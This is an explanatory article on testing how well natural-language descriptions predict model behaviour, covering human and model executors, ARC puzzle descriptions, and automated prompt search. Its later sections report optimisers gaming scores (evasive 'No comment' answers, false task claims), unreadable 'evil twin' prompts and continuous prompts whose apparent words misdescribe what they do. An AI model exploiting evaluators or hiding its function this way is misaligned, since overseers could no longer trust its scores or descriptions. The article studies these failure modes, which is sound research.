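Suppose a function replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa". The description "reverse the word" is wrong, since it gives "elppa". But a grader using that description will probably still choose "flppa" if the alternatives are "APPLE" and "bpple".

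GPT-4's descriptions of functions on text scored 82% on this test. When the researchers ran code that GPT-4 had written for the same functions and compared the outputs exactly, the success rate was 23%. Bad code rather than vague descriptions may explain some of that gap, but the researchers note that the multiple-choice test penalises unspecific or slightly wrong descriptions less. A harder version would take its alternatives from rules similar to the correct one, and would include "elppa".

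### Scoring an explanation only where it applies

Simulation precision, the share of a reader's predictions that match the described model's outputs, has a similar weakness because it ignores inputs for which the explanation implies no answer. Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions that each explanation was likely to answer. For yes/no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, people could infer an answer from the explanation for only about 59% of the follow-ups in the most varied set. The other follow-ups don't lower the explanation's precision, so the researcher should also report coverage, the share of inputs for which the explanation implies an answer.

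Even where the explanations applied, they were often misleading. GPT-4's had a precision of 81–84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. One of its explanations was that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4's answer was that pork belly wasn't hard to find. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation seemed had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01–0.02).

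Chen and colleagues also measure *generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between the follow-up questions that an explanation answers. One version of similarity divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three words, so their similarity is 0.33, and an explanation that answers only these two has a generality of 0.67. Generality had almost no correlation with precision either, so neither can substitute for the other. Generality also depends on wording, since two questions can test the same part of a rule while sharing few words.

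Vague descriptions can score well more easily when outputs are open-ended. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a reader uses an explanation to infer a set of possible outputs, and the prediction is correct if the model's actual output is in that set. The explanation "Writes a summary of the article" would therefore give a correct prediction for nearly any summary. To avoid this, the method counts an input only if the explanation considerably narrows the possible outputs.

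The type of follow-up question can also change which explanations seem useful. Hong and Roth compared several ways of writing follow-up questions and measured how much an explanation improved a language model's predictions. For a weaker predictor, replacing a key term with a related one produced the largest gain in four of six settings. For a stronger predictor, changing a quantifier, such as from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", was among the most reliable ways to show a gain. Adding background facts to the question produced a much smaller gain with the stronger predictor, which was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one.

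## People or language models as executors

Most of the scores so far came from language models following descriptions. A model's score shows whether that model can use the description. If the description is going into an auditor's report, the researcher also needs to know whether people can understand and apply it, which only a test with people measures directly.

### What changes when a person follows the description

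People and models fail at different tasks. "Translate from Gujarati to Marathi" is a complete description, but most English speakers would score zero with it. The researcher therefore has to recruit people who can do the task, and can check their ability with a verified instruction or solved examples, as with a weak model.

Length affects people more than models. A model can easily reread a description with 40 exceptions each time it gets a new input, whereas a person will skim the list, remember some of it and get tired. A low score from human executors may therefore mean that the description is correct but too long to use, which is still a fault in something written for people.

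A person changes during the test. Someone who works through 50 inputs in a row gets faster and may settle on one reading of an ambiguous phrase. If the researcher reveals the right answer after each input, the person can learn the rule from those answers and stop needing the description. Researchers can keep a language model from learning from earlier inputs by starting a new conversation for each one.

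People don't share the odd responses that a particular model may have to certain wording. The text "The friend wrote the following output:" apparently led InstructGPT to put sentences in the passive voice, but it would puzzle a person who received it as an instruction.

### Solving puzzles from someone else's words

In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) had people both write and follow descriptions of puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual reasoning tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input.

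One participant, the describer, saw the example pairs and wrote instructions in three parts: what to expect in the input, how large to make the output grid, and what to do. The describer then had to solve the new input, and the researchers discarded the instructions of anyone who failed. Another participant, the builder, saw only the instructions and the new input, and drew the output with tools for painting, copying and filling areas. The final analysis included 323 people, who earned a small bonus for each success.

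For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one builder drew the correct grid from the words alone. The researchers named this collection of descriptions LARC, for Language-complete ARC.

The 88% is higher than the builders' success rate, which was only about 50%, because a puzzle could get several attempts. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. The 88% is good evidence that words can convey most of these puzzles, but researchers should expect a success rate closer to 50% with one description and one reader.

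A builder is very unlikely to draw a whole grid correctly by luck, so each success is more informative than a correct yes-or-no answer. But some input grids may suggest what to do without any instructions, for instance if a regular pattern has a piece missing. A group of builders with no description would have shown how often this happens.

Builders' failures are harder to interpret, since people also make mistakes when they can see the examples. In *H-ARC* (2024), people solved an average of 59.9% of ARC's training puzzles on the first attempt and 76.2% within three. The comparison is rough because the participants and procedures differ, but it suggests that some of the LARC builders' failures came from the difficulty of working with grids.

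Describers got better at solving puzzles from their own instructions as they went on, but builders didn't improve. Acquaviva and colleagues suggest that builders didn't improve because they had no control over the quality of the instructions. Another likely reason is that each puzzle had a new rule, so practice on one helped little with the next. Practice should matter more when one person applies the same description to many inputs.

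To save money, the researchers used an algorithm that decided after each result which puzzle needed another description or another builder. The collection cost $3,667, compared with at least $10,800 for 20 contributions to every puzzle. This is a sensible way to find descriptions that work but a poor way to compare them, because one description may have had a single builder and another several. For scoring, each description should get the same number of builders.

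### What the descriptions contained besides steps

The researchers labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions by function. Direct commands, such as "Fill each enclosed hole with yellow", were only about as common as *framing* and *validation* phrases. Describers used framing to tell the builder what to look for, such as an area with four colours, and validation to let the builder check the result, as in "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other". They also restated steps in different words and gave concrete examples.

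These additions help a reader who misunderstands a command. A builder whose blue boxes don't touch knows something went wrong and can try another reading. A program that turns each phrase into one operation can't do this. Validation can therefore raise a person's score, or the score of a model that checks its work, even when the commands alone are ambiguous.

Machines of the time could do very little with the descriptions. The researchers designed a programming language with 103 basic operations and a system that searched for a program to solve each puzzle. On 183 test puzzles, the system solved at most one from the descriptions alone, 18 from the examples alone and 22 from both. The examples helped more because the system could run each candidate program on them and reject the ones that failed.

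A later appendix reports that GPT-4, which read the grids as text, solved 109 of the 354 LARC puzzles across three prompts: words alone, examples alone, and both. It failed one puzzle on words alone because the description mentioned drilling a hole, which is ambiguous. It failed another on examples alone because it didn't work out that the colours depended on size, which the description stated.

In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), GPT-4 wrote Python programs from descriptions of 100 ARC puzzles. For 49 of them, a person picked out a correct description from GPT-4's attempts, but only 33 puzzles ended up with a working program. LARC's human-written descriptions did about as well. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a gain of about 10 percentage points from adding human descriptions to the prompt.

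These results are too old to show how well a 2026 model would do as a builder. The LARC descriptions are public, so a researcher could give them to a current model and compare it with the human builders puzzle by puzzle. The puzzles are also public, so a model may have memorised some answers, and the comparison would need a null instruction as a control.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested newer models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a different method. The models solved similar puzzles and stated the rule for each, and the researchers classified the rules by hand. An expert classifying rules can recognise a correct one even if it is badly worded, whereas a builder's attempt shows whether someone who doesn't already know the rule can use it.

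### Testing people before and after an explanation

LARC measured whether people produced the correct answer. Tests of whether people can predict a model's outputs, including its mistakes, usually follow Hase and Bansal's forward test, which measures how much people's predictions improve after they see explanations of the study examples.

Each person provides their own baseline, so a group of unusually good predictors doesn't make the explanations look better than they are. The explanations accompany the study examples, not the test inputs, so they can't simply reveal the answers being tested. But by the second round, people have already seen the examples and the test inputs, so they might improve from practice even without explanations. Having a group complete both rounds without explanations would measure this practice effect.

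Hong and Roth adapted the before-and-after comparison to individual answers. They recruited 28 student volunteers with good English, 18 of whom were very familiar with language models. In each trial, participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The study used 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each. The table shows some of the results.

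| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Changes a condition | 36% | 40% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Changes a quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| All seven kinds | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations raised participants' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. But prediction accuracy rose by only two percentage points overall, which could easily come from chance or practice.

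Participants' written reasons partly explain this. Explanations worked best when they contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict an answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

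People did worse than guessing on follow-up questions that changed a condition. For example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace bowling pins. One follow-up question was whether they could if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. GPT-4's explanation was about ordinary Oscars, so people couldn't tell from it whether GPT-4 would change its answer.

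The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses *plausibility* for how understandable an explanation appears to people and *utility* for whether it helps them do what they want to do. Confidence, which is closer to plausibility, diverged here from prediction accuracy, which is a measure of utility.

### Comparing the human predictions with model predictions

Chen and colleagues had used both people and models as simulators, and Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, but by only two for people.

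Those gains aren't directly comparable. People had to answer yes or no every time, while the models could also respond that they couldn't tell, which counted as wrong. A model could therefore gain a lot just by answering yes or no more often.

GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on follow-up questions written by GPT-4 from 47.6% to 80.7%, with declined questions counted as wrong. Much of this gain came from answering more of the questions, 91.4% with explanations compared with 56.6% without them. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

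That is still much larger than the one-point gain for people on the same kind of follow-up. But the people saw only 50 of the original questions, which may have been harder than average.

The models were also poor substitutes for people on individual questions. The model judge made the same prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Guessing yes or no at random would produce 50% agreement. The 60.1% and 59.1% figures match the averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the paper's detailed breakdown. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, averaged only 56.6% in both phases. A more capable model may therefore be better at predicting another model but worse as a substitute for a human reader.

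### Prompts that models can use and people can't

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared readable prompts for completing facts with strings from AutoPrompt, the search program that also produced the BERT-base strings. One task was to name the continent a place is in, with the prompt inserted between the place's name and the answer. With one small model, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better than the readable prompt "belongs to the continent of".

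| Model | Readable prompts | Machine-generated strings |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 29.5% | 43.4% |
| OPT-1.3b | 28.8% | 46.1% |

The comparison somewhat favours the strings, because the program fitted them to as many as 1,000 known facts of each kind, while the readable prompts had no such fitting. But with either model as the executor, the strings would score higher than a clear statement of the task. They also activated largely different parts of the networks from the readable prompts. Prompts made of invented vectors instead of words did better still, and these cannot be shown to a person as text.

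In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for garbled text that has the same effect on a model as a given readable prompt. They had Vicuna 7B, a small open model, write 100 documents from a readable prompt such as "Describe the star formation process." A program then searched for another prompt that made those documents as probable as possible. For comparison, GPT-4 read the documents and guessed the prompt.

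GPT-4 guessed that the original prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The program produced a garbled prompt that began with "Produ bundcules" and ended with "of stars efect". The researchers compared each with the original using Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect match. GPT-4's guess scored 16.3, and the garbled prompt scored 4.4. When the program started from GPT-4's guesses, its prompts scored better than the guesses for 92 of 100 original prompts.

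A person would prefer GPT-4's question because it conveys the topic and most of the task. The question may have scored badly because Vicuna responds to questions in a slightly different style than to commands, and the divergence measures style as well as content.

Testing on more models doesn't reliably expose these prompts. Melamed and colleagues ran 100 of them on other models and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro's responses got the top rating for 75 prompts, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. So a researcher who scored descriptions with several models could still select one that nobody can read.

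The garbled prompts still contain some meaningful pieces, though. One contained "aerate soil", the Hungarian word for "two" and a string beginning with "ways", which together cover most of "Name two ways to aerate soil." In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied ten-token strings that make a model write a particular sentence. They could shorten 73% of the strings without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were filler that many other tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely related to the output. The last token mattered most and often led naturally into the sentence.

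The tokens that the four researchers marked as important tended to have few replacements. But the researchers could see the model's output while marking. A person following the string as an instruction wouldn't have that help.

These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) is a partial follow-up with a wider range of open and commercial models. The researchers rewrote passages as text that looks like noise to a human reader, and models could still answer questions about them. The passages described invented people and things, so the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. This tests whether models can extract information from garbled text, which is similar to following a garbled description but not the same. It is an open question whether the newest models also respond to such text, but researchers can test this on the executor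 they use.

Human executors immediately show when a description is unreadable, because they do no better with it than with a null instruction. They are much less useful for detecting a readable description that is slightly wrong, because they use what they already know to make up for the error. A program that follows the description literally is better at finding such errors. If told to add an "s" to each word, many people would still turn "wolf" into "wolves", because they assume that the writer wanted plurals. They also know what film reviews are for and which city people usually mean when they mention a country, so they can often guess the intended task from a flawed description.

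### Running people and models on the same test

A joint test can separate some of these explanations. For the review classifier, it might work like this:

1. Choose one set of reviews, including plenty that mention price, and use the classifier's own labels as the targets.
2. Assign each participant at random to description A, description B or a null instruction, and show the permitted labels to everyone.
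3. Give several models the same descriptions, null instruction and reviews, with a new conversation for each review.
4. Require an answer every time from people and models alike, and ask separately whether it was a guess.
5. Withhold the correct labels until the end.
6. Subtract each executor's null score, then compare people and models review by review.

Each participant should follow only one description, because someone who has read B can't forget the price rule while following A. This requires more people than a before-and-after test, but it avoids the practice problem.

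Having many people answer a few questions each is better than having a few people answer many. Someone who misreads the description will probably misread it throughout, so their answers aren't independent. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then N answers are worth about N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 400 answers from 20 people are worth about 138, while 400 answers from 40 people are worth about 211.

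The gains over the null instruction suggest where to look next.

| Gain for people | Gain for models | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The description is usable, though both may be correcting it |
| High | Low | The models lack the skill or misread the wording |
| Low | High | The text is unreadable or too long, or the participants lack the knowledge |
| Low | Low | The description is wrong or vague, or nobody needed it |

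The comparison should be made review by review because average gains can hide disagreements. If people and a model both score 90%, they may have failed on the same reviews, which suggests a gap in the description. If they failed on different reviews, the executors are a more likely cause.

Human answers are expensive, so a researcher may want to run a model on many inputs and people on only a few. The inputs that both received then provide a correction:

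estimated human score = model's score on all inputs + (human score − model's score on shared inputs)

Suppose a model scores 90% on 2,000 inputs. On a random 100 of these, people score 80% and the model scores 88%. The estimated human score on all 2,000 is 90 + (80 − 88), or 82%.

How much the model's answers help depends on how often only the model or only the person is right. If only the model was right on 10 of the shared inputs and only the person was right on two, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 4 points from the human answers alone. Adding the model's answers therefore reduces the error as much as adding roughly 40 more human answers would. This assumes that the human answers are independent, for example because a different person answered each input.

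With the level of agreement in Hong and Roth's study, the correction would make the estimate less precise. If two executors disagree on 40% of yes/no questions, exactly one of them is right on each of those questions. The corrected estimate from 100 shared questions would then have a standard error of about 6 points, compared with about 5 for the human answers alone.

The researcher also has to measure the correction separately for each description. An eight-point correction measured on readable descriptions would be badly wrong for "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which a model can use but a person can't.

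## Searching and training for a high score

A score of 86% is decent evidence that a description is good if someone wrote only that one, but weaker evidence if a program tried 100 descriptions and kept the one with that score. The score depends on how well the description's content fits the task, how the executor happens to react to its wording, and luck in the choice of test inputs. A person writing one honest description is only trying to get the content right. A search keeps the highest-scoring description, so it also favours descriptions that happen to suit the executor or the chosen test inputs.

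### How the search works

Most search methods follow the same loop:

1. A language model proposes several descriptions.
2. An executor follows each one on a set of inputs.
3. The program ranks the descriptions by score.
4. The language model rewrites the best ones.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the score stops improving.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). For each of Honovich and colleagues' 24 tasks, APE gave InstructGPT five solved examples, had it generate 50 instructions, and kept the one with the highest execution accuracy. Rewriting the best instructions usually added little, so APE skips step 4 by default.

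APE's instructions did at least as well as the human-written ones on all 24 tasks. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 81.0% for APE's instructions and 74.9% for the human ones. But Honovich and colleagues had only checked the human instructions for correctness, while APE had selected its own for high scores. Selecting the best human instruction for each task in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

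APE searches for a prompt that scores well, whether or not it describes the task. When Zhou and colleagues used it to improve on "Let's think step by step" for maths problems, it added the words "to be sure we have the right answer". The new prompt raised InstructGPT's accuracy on one set of school maths problems from 40.7% to 43.0%, but the added words contain no information about the problems.

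Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, wanted a readable explanation of the data. Their method looks for the fluent text s that maximises

Σᵢ f(render(s, xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here render combines the description with one input and its correct output, and f is the log-probability that a language model assigns to the resulting text. Unlike execution accuracy, this score can improve when a description makes the correct answer more likely but not yet the model's most likely answer.

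In the paper's example, the task is to add two numbers. The candidates include "Combine the numbers", "Return the output" and "Sum in order". iPrompt keeps the best few, cuts each off at a random point and has the model write a new ending, so "Sum in order" might become "Sum" and then "Sum the numbers". Most descriptions had a limit of six tokens.

The researchers knew the true rule for each task, so they could check whether the search had found it. They counted a description as correct if it contained a suitable keyword, such as "add", "sum" or "+". The table shows how often the top-ranked description passed.

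| Tasks | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Descriptions written without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maths | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Allen NLI language tasks | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| Instruction induction | 28% | 8% | 1% |

Checking for keywords is a crude test, since "add the squares of the numbers" would pass as a description of addition. The researchers therefore also had four PhD students rate how accurate and understandable the descriptions were. On maths, iPrompt's average rating was 60 on a normalised scale, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. The third measure, *mean reciprocal rank*, is the average of 1/r across tasks, where r is the rank of the first correct description. A task scores 1 if that description came first and 1/3 if it came third. On maths, iPrompt averaged 0.69 and AutoPrompt 0.14, so iPrompt often found the right rule but didn't always rank it first.

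More recent optimisers use failures to guide the rewriting. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads a record of the system's reasoning and tool use, describes what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt. The method combines lessons from prompts with different strengths by drawing on the *Pareto frontier* of its attempts, meaning those that no other attempt beats in every respect. It outperformed MIPROv2 by more than 10%, including a 12% gain on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. As with the chess prompts that Lesort and colleagues optimised, these gains presumably come from better advice rather than a better description.

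Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, observed that prompt optimisation often produces a generic instruction instead of a description of the pattern in the data. In their method, one model makes predictions from a description, and another examines the errors and revises the description to capture the pattern. This makes the search more likely to produce a real description, but a low error rate still doesn't prove the description is right.

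### How much of the winning score is luck

Suppose 100 candidates each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 50 inputs. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the winner will score about 86% even though its true accuracy is 70%, like the others.

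With 10 candidates, the winner would appear to score about 80%, and with 1,000, about 90%. Using more inputs reduces this exaggeration, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. With 100 candidates and 500 inputs, the winner would appear to score about 75%.

These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent. But all the candidates are scored on the same inputs and often fail on the same hard ones, which narrows the gap between the best score and the average. If the correlation between any two candidates' results is 0.5, the expected gap falls from about 16 points to about 11.5.

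Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around 70%, the best of 100 will appear to score about 90% but will truly be about 77% accurate. It is a better description, but its score overstates the improvement. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on separate test inputs kept rising, though by less and less, as they increased the number of candidates from 4 to 128, so their search was finding better prompts.

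Testing the winning description once on fresh inputs removes the upward bias from its score, though the new score can still be too high or too low by chance. If the researcher dislikes the result, resumes the search and tests the new winner on the same inputs, those inputs have become part of the search and the score may be biased upwards again.

### Exploiting the executor

Testing on new inputs doesn't help when a description scores well because of the executor's habits, since those habits carry over. For example, Zhou and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. They tried 200 instructions on 100 questions and kept the 10 that produced the highest rate of truthful answers. The results held up on the other 717 questions, so they weren't due to luck. But some instructions scored very high on truthfulness by leading the model to give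 answers such as "No comment", which are never false but rarely useful.

A false statement about the task can also raise the score. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a popular type of optimiser in which a language model criticises wrong answers and suggests changes to the prompt. These suggestions are called *textual gradients*, by analogy with the numerical gradients used to train neural networks.

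One of their tests was Web of Lies, a set of puzzles in which characters accuse each other of lying. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to work out whether each of three characters was telling the truth, and "unknown" was occasionally the right answer. The researchers took one especially successful prompt, split it into eight sections, and tested the prompt with each section removed and each section on its own. The third section, which contained the false claim that the puzzles always have definitive answers, clearly affected the score.

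The researchers traced how this claim got into the prompt. In one batch, the model had answered "unknown" for everything. The model acting as critic marked this wrong, but it also wrongly claimed that all three characters in one puzzle were truthful, when one character's status couldn't be determined. Later feedback generalised this into the claim that the puzzles always have definite solutions. Claude answered "unknown" much too readily, so the false claim corrected a real weakness and raised accuracy. When the optimiser saw the true answers instead of the critic's opinion, it typically wrote more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". Claude often followed this advice only partly and gave up early, so it scored lower.

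An invented example with 100 one-character puzzles shows why a different executor might reverse the result. Ninety have a definite answer, and the right answer to the other 10 is "unknown".

| Executor and description | Right on 90 definite puzzles | Right on 10 unknown puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up easily, true description | 70 | 10 | 80% |
| Gives up easily, "never answer unknown" | 85 | 0 | 85% |
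| Reliable, true description | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| Reliable, "never answer unknown" | 90 | 0 | 90% |

A search that uses the first executor will choose the false description, and that description will still score highest on new puzzles of the same kind, however many are used.

Melcer and colleagues also tested whether the optimiser needs correct answers. They gave it wrong ones, for example by adding a random number between −10 and 10 to the answers to arithmetic problems. Across three datasets, accuracy was not significantly lower than when they optimised on the right answers. Even after 100 rounds with consistently wrong answers, the prompts didn't lead the model to reproduce those answers. The tests could have missed small effects, particularly where they included only five trials. Still, the results suggest that the optimiser learned very little about which output belongs to which input.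 The researchers think it mostly learned general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short enough to avoid the length limit.

In a further experiment on Web of Lies, generating five new prompts at each step and keeping the best if it beat the current prompt gave better results than accepting each new prompt automatically. Generating one new prompt and keeping it only if it beat the current one made no significant difference. In this case at least, the benefit seems to have come mainly from having several chances to find a prompt that worked.

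Earlier research found an even larger gap between what a prompt does and what its words mean. A *continuous prompt* is a list of vectors that a program adjusts directly, so it doesn't have to correspond to any words. One way to interpret it is to replace each vector with the word whose own vector is most similar. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, deliberately looked for continuous prompts that would do one task while their nearest words described something else. They minimised

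task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text

where γ controls how closely the prompt must match the text. They used five classification tasks and 62 irrelevant texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. With GPT-2 Large, the prompts typically matched at least 94% of the chosen text and lost less than 2% of their accuracy. One of them sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

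Prompts whose nearest words described the true task lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, much the same as prompts that matched irrelevant text. Many different vectors have the same nearest word, so the program could change what the prompt did without changing its nearest words.

A search over actual words doesn't have this freedom, because the executor receives the same words as the reader. But Khashabi and colleagues' results show why adding a readability score to the objective isn't enough, since a search can score well on both accuracy and readability with text that is irrelevant to the task.

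### Training a describer with the score as its reward

A researcher can also use the score to train the describer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is simulatability, the describer learns to write whatever leads the simulator to better predictions. Training can exploit flaws in the score even more than a search does, because the describer can learn a trick that raises the score and use it in every later description.

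Pres and colleagues tested this kind of training, which they call Self-CTRL, on Llama 3.1 8B. Their simplest experiment involved 100 imaginary biased coins. They first taught the model to produce sequences of flips for each coin, and told it the bias of only 50 coins. For 40 of the others, they had it state the probability of heads, p, and rewarded it with

[h log p + t log(1 − p)]/(h + t)

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails in a sequence that the model had generated. If it generated 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 earns −0.61, while 0.5 earns −0.69 and 0.9 earns −0.76. The reward is highest when the stated probability matches the model's own flips, so vagueness and exaggeration both cost points.

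The training brought the stated biases much closer to the actual ones. The researchers measured the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative if stating the average bias for every coin would do better. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins. It reached 0.64 on 10 coins the researchers had left out of this training, about the same as when they trained the model on the true biases of the 40 coins instead.

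Natural-language rules are harder to reward. In the second experiment, Llama stated a rule for how it handles a category of request and separately answered a request from that category. Eight copies of Llama, each told to favour or reject a particular theory of ethics, then judged whether the answer complied with the rule, and the reward was their average verdict. The judges had different values so that they would disagree about a vague rule such as "be safe", which the model had often settled on for every category in earlier attempts.

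The researchers had first wanted the judges to predict Llama's answers from the rule. But the predictions varied too little to be useful for training, and it was hard to stop the judges from rating whether an answer was good instead of applying the rule. Asking whether an answer complied with the rule was easier but less strict. Almost any answer to a question about holiday plans complies with a rule that forbids only bomb-making, so such a rule can get a high reward without helping anyone predict a specific answer.

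In the final test, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without Llama's stated rule. Before training, the rules made the predictions slightly worse, with a normalised gain of −0.09. After training on explanations, the gain was 0.81, so the rules removed about four-fifths of the errors that Gemini made without them. This is strong evidence that the new rules were more informative, since Gemini was neither the describer nor one of the judges.

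The second test is less convincing. Gemini read each rule and wrote one request that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The share of requests meant to be refused that Llama did refuse rose from 36% to 92%, but training had also changed what the rules prohibited. In one example, the trained privacy rule prohibited instructions for identity theft, and Gemini asked how to get someone's Social Security number. Given a rule from a different kind of training, Gemini asked for a made-up passport number, which is much closer to the borderline. If trained rules mention only extreme harms, Gemini will tend to write extreme requests, which most models refuse anyway. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier test questions.

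The paper's examples show the same narrowing. Llama was asked to settle a family's argument about holiday plans. Its original rule was not to imply that it had consciousness or human emotions, but it announced a decision anyway, and none of the eight judges considered this compliant. After training, it still wrote a decision, but its rule for that category prohibited only severe harms, such as instructions for hacking credit card systems, and all eight judges accepted the answer. The new rule may well be accurate, and a developer would want to know that the model will do almost anything in this category. But a developer would learn little from it about how the model handles ordinary requests.

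### Changing the behaviour to fit the description

Pres and colleagues also did the reverse, training Llama's answers to match its stated rules. This reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless messages from 1% to 10%. Training both the rules and the answers reduced the success rate of those attempts to 3.5%, and the resulting rules gave Gemini a normalised gain of 0.66.

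Making behaviour easier to describe can be a reasonable aim. If the review classifier is supposed to judge sentiment, a developer may prefer to remove the price rule rather than document it. Description A, "say whether the review is positive", then describes the classifier completely. Users can predict what the classifier will do, and auditors have fewer exceptions to look for.

Pres and colleagues warn that this training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. They found little loss of general ability in their experiment, but a model that does difficult scientific work might lose more.

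Changing the model is a confound when the aim is to find out what an existing model does. The change would raise description A's score from 90% to 100% without teaching the describer anything about the original classifier. Even training only the explanations can change the answers, because the same weights produce both. Pres and colleagues added a penalty to limit this drift.

Keeping a copy of the original model makes it possible to separate the two effects. If d₀ and d₁ are the descriptions before and after training, and M₀ and M₁ are the models, then

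S(d₁, M₁) − S(d₀, M₀) = [S(d₁, M₀) − S(d₀, M₀)] + [S(d₁, M₁) − S(d₁, M₀)]

where S(d, M) is the score of description d against the outputs of model M. Suppose the score rises from 60% to 90%, but the new description scores only 70% against the original model. The description then accounts for 10 points of the improvement, and the change in behaviour accounts for the other 20.

### What each remedy stops

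No single check covers everything that a search can exploit.

| Remedy | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random inputs | Luck on the search inputs | Anything that reliably works on the executor |
| A different executor for the final score | Wording that suits only the search executor | Habits that both executors share |
| Fluency constraint | Meaningless strings | Readable false statements |
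| Length limit | Long lists of answers or advice | Short false statements |
| Held-out discriminating inputs | Wrong rules that fail on those inputs | Mistakes that nobody thought to test |
| Human reading | Claims that the reader can recognise as false | Plausible mistakes |

Besides using fresh inputs, it probably helps most to compute the final score with a different executor. Singh and colleagues searched with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and tested the resulting maths prompts on other models.

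| Executor | Correct prompt | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, used in the search | 54.0% | 51.5% | 41.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT model with 20 billion parameters | 76.1% | 54.4% | 23.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3 | 76.0% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 28.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | 12.7% | 19.3% | 18.9% | 8.4% |

On GPT-J, iPrompt's descriptions scored only 2.5 points below the correct prompts, even though 40% of the top-ranked ones had failed the keyword test. On the 20-billion-parameter model, they scored almost 22 points below. The gap was wider partly because the larger models could do tasks that GPT-J couldn't do even with the right prompt, which is also a reason to use a more capable executor for the final score. OPT 6.7B was no use for this, since it scored only 12.7% with the correct prompts.

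Self-CTRL is a second example. When Pres and colleagues trained only Llama's answers, the judges' consistency scores rose, but the rules gave Gemini a normalised gain of −0.29, worse than before training. The researchers suggest that the rules were still vague, so Gemini and the Llama judges interpreted them differently.

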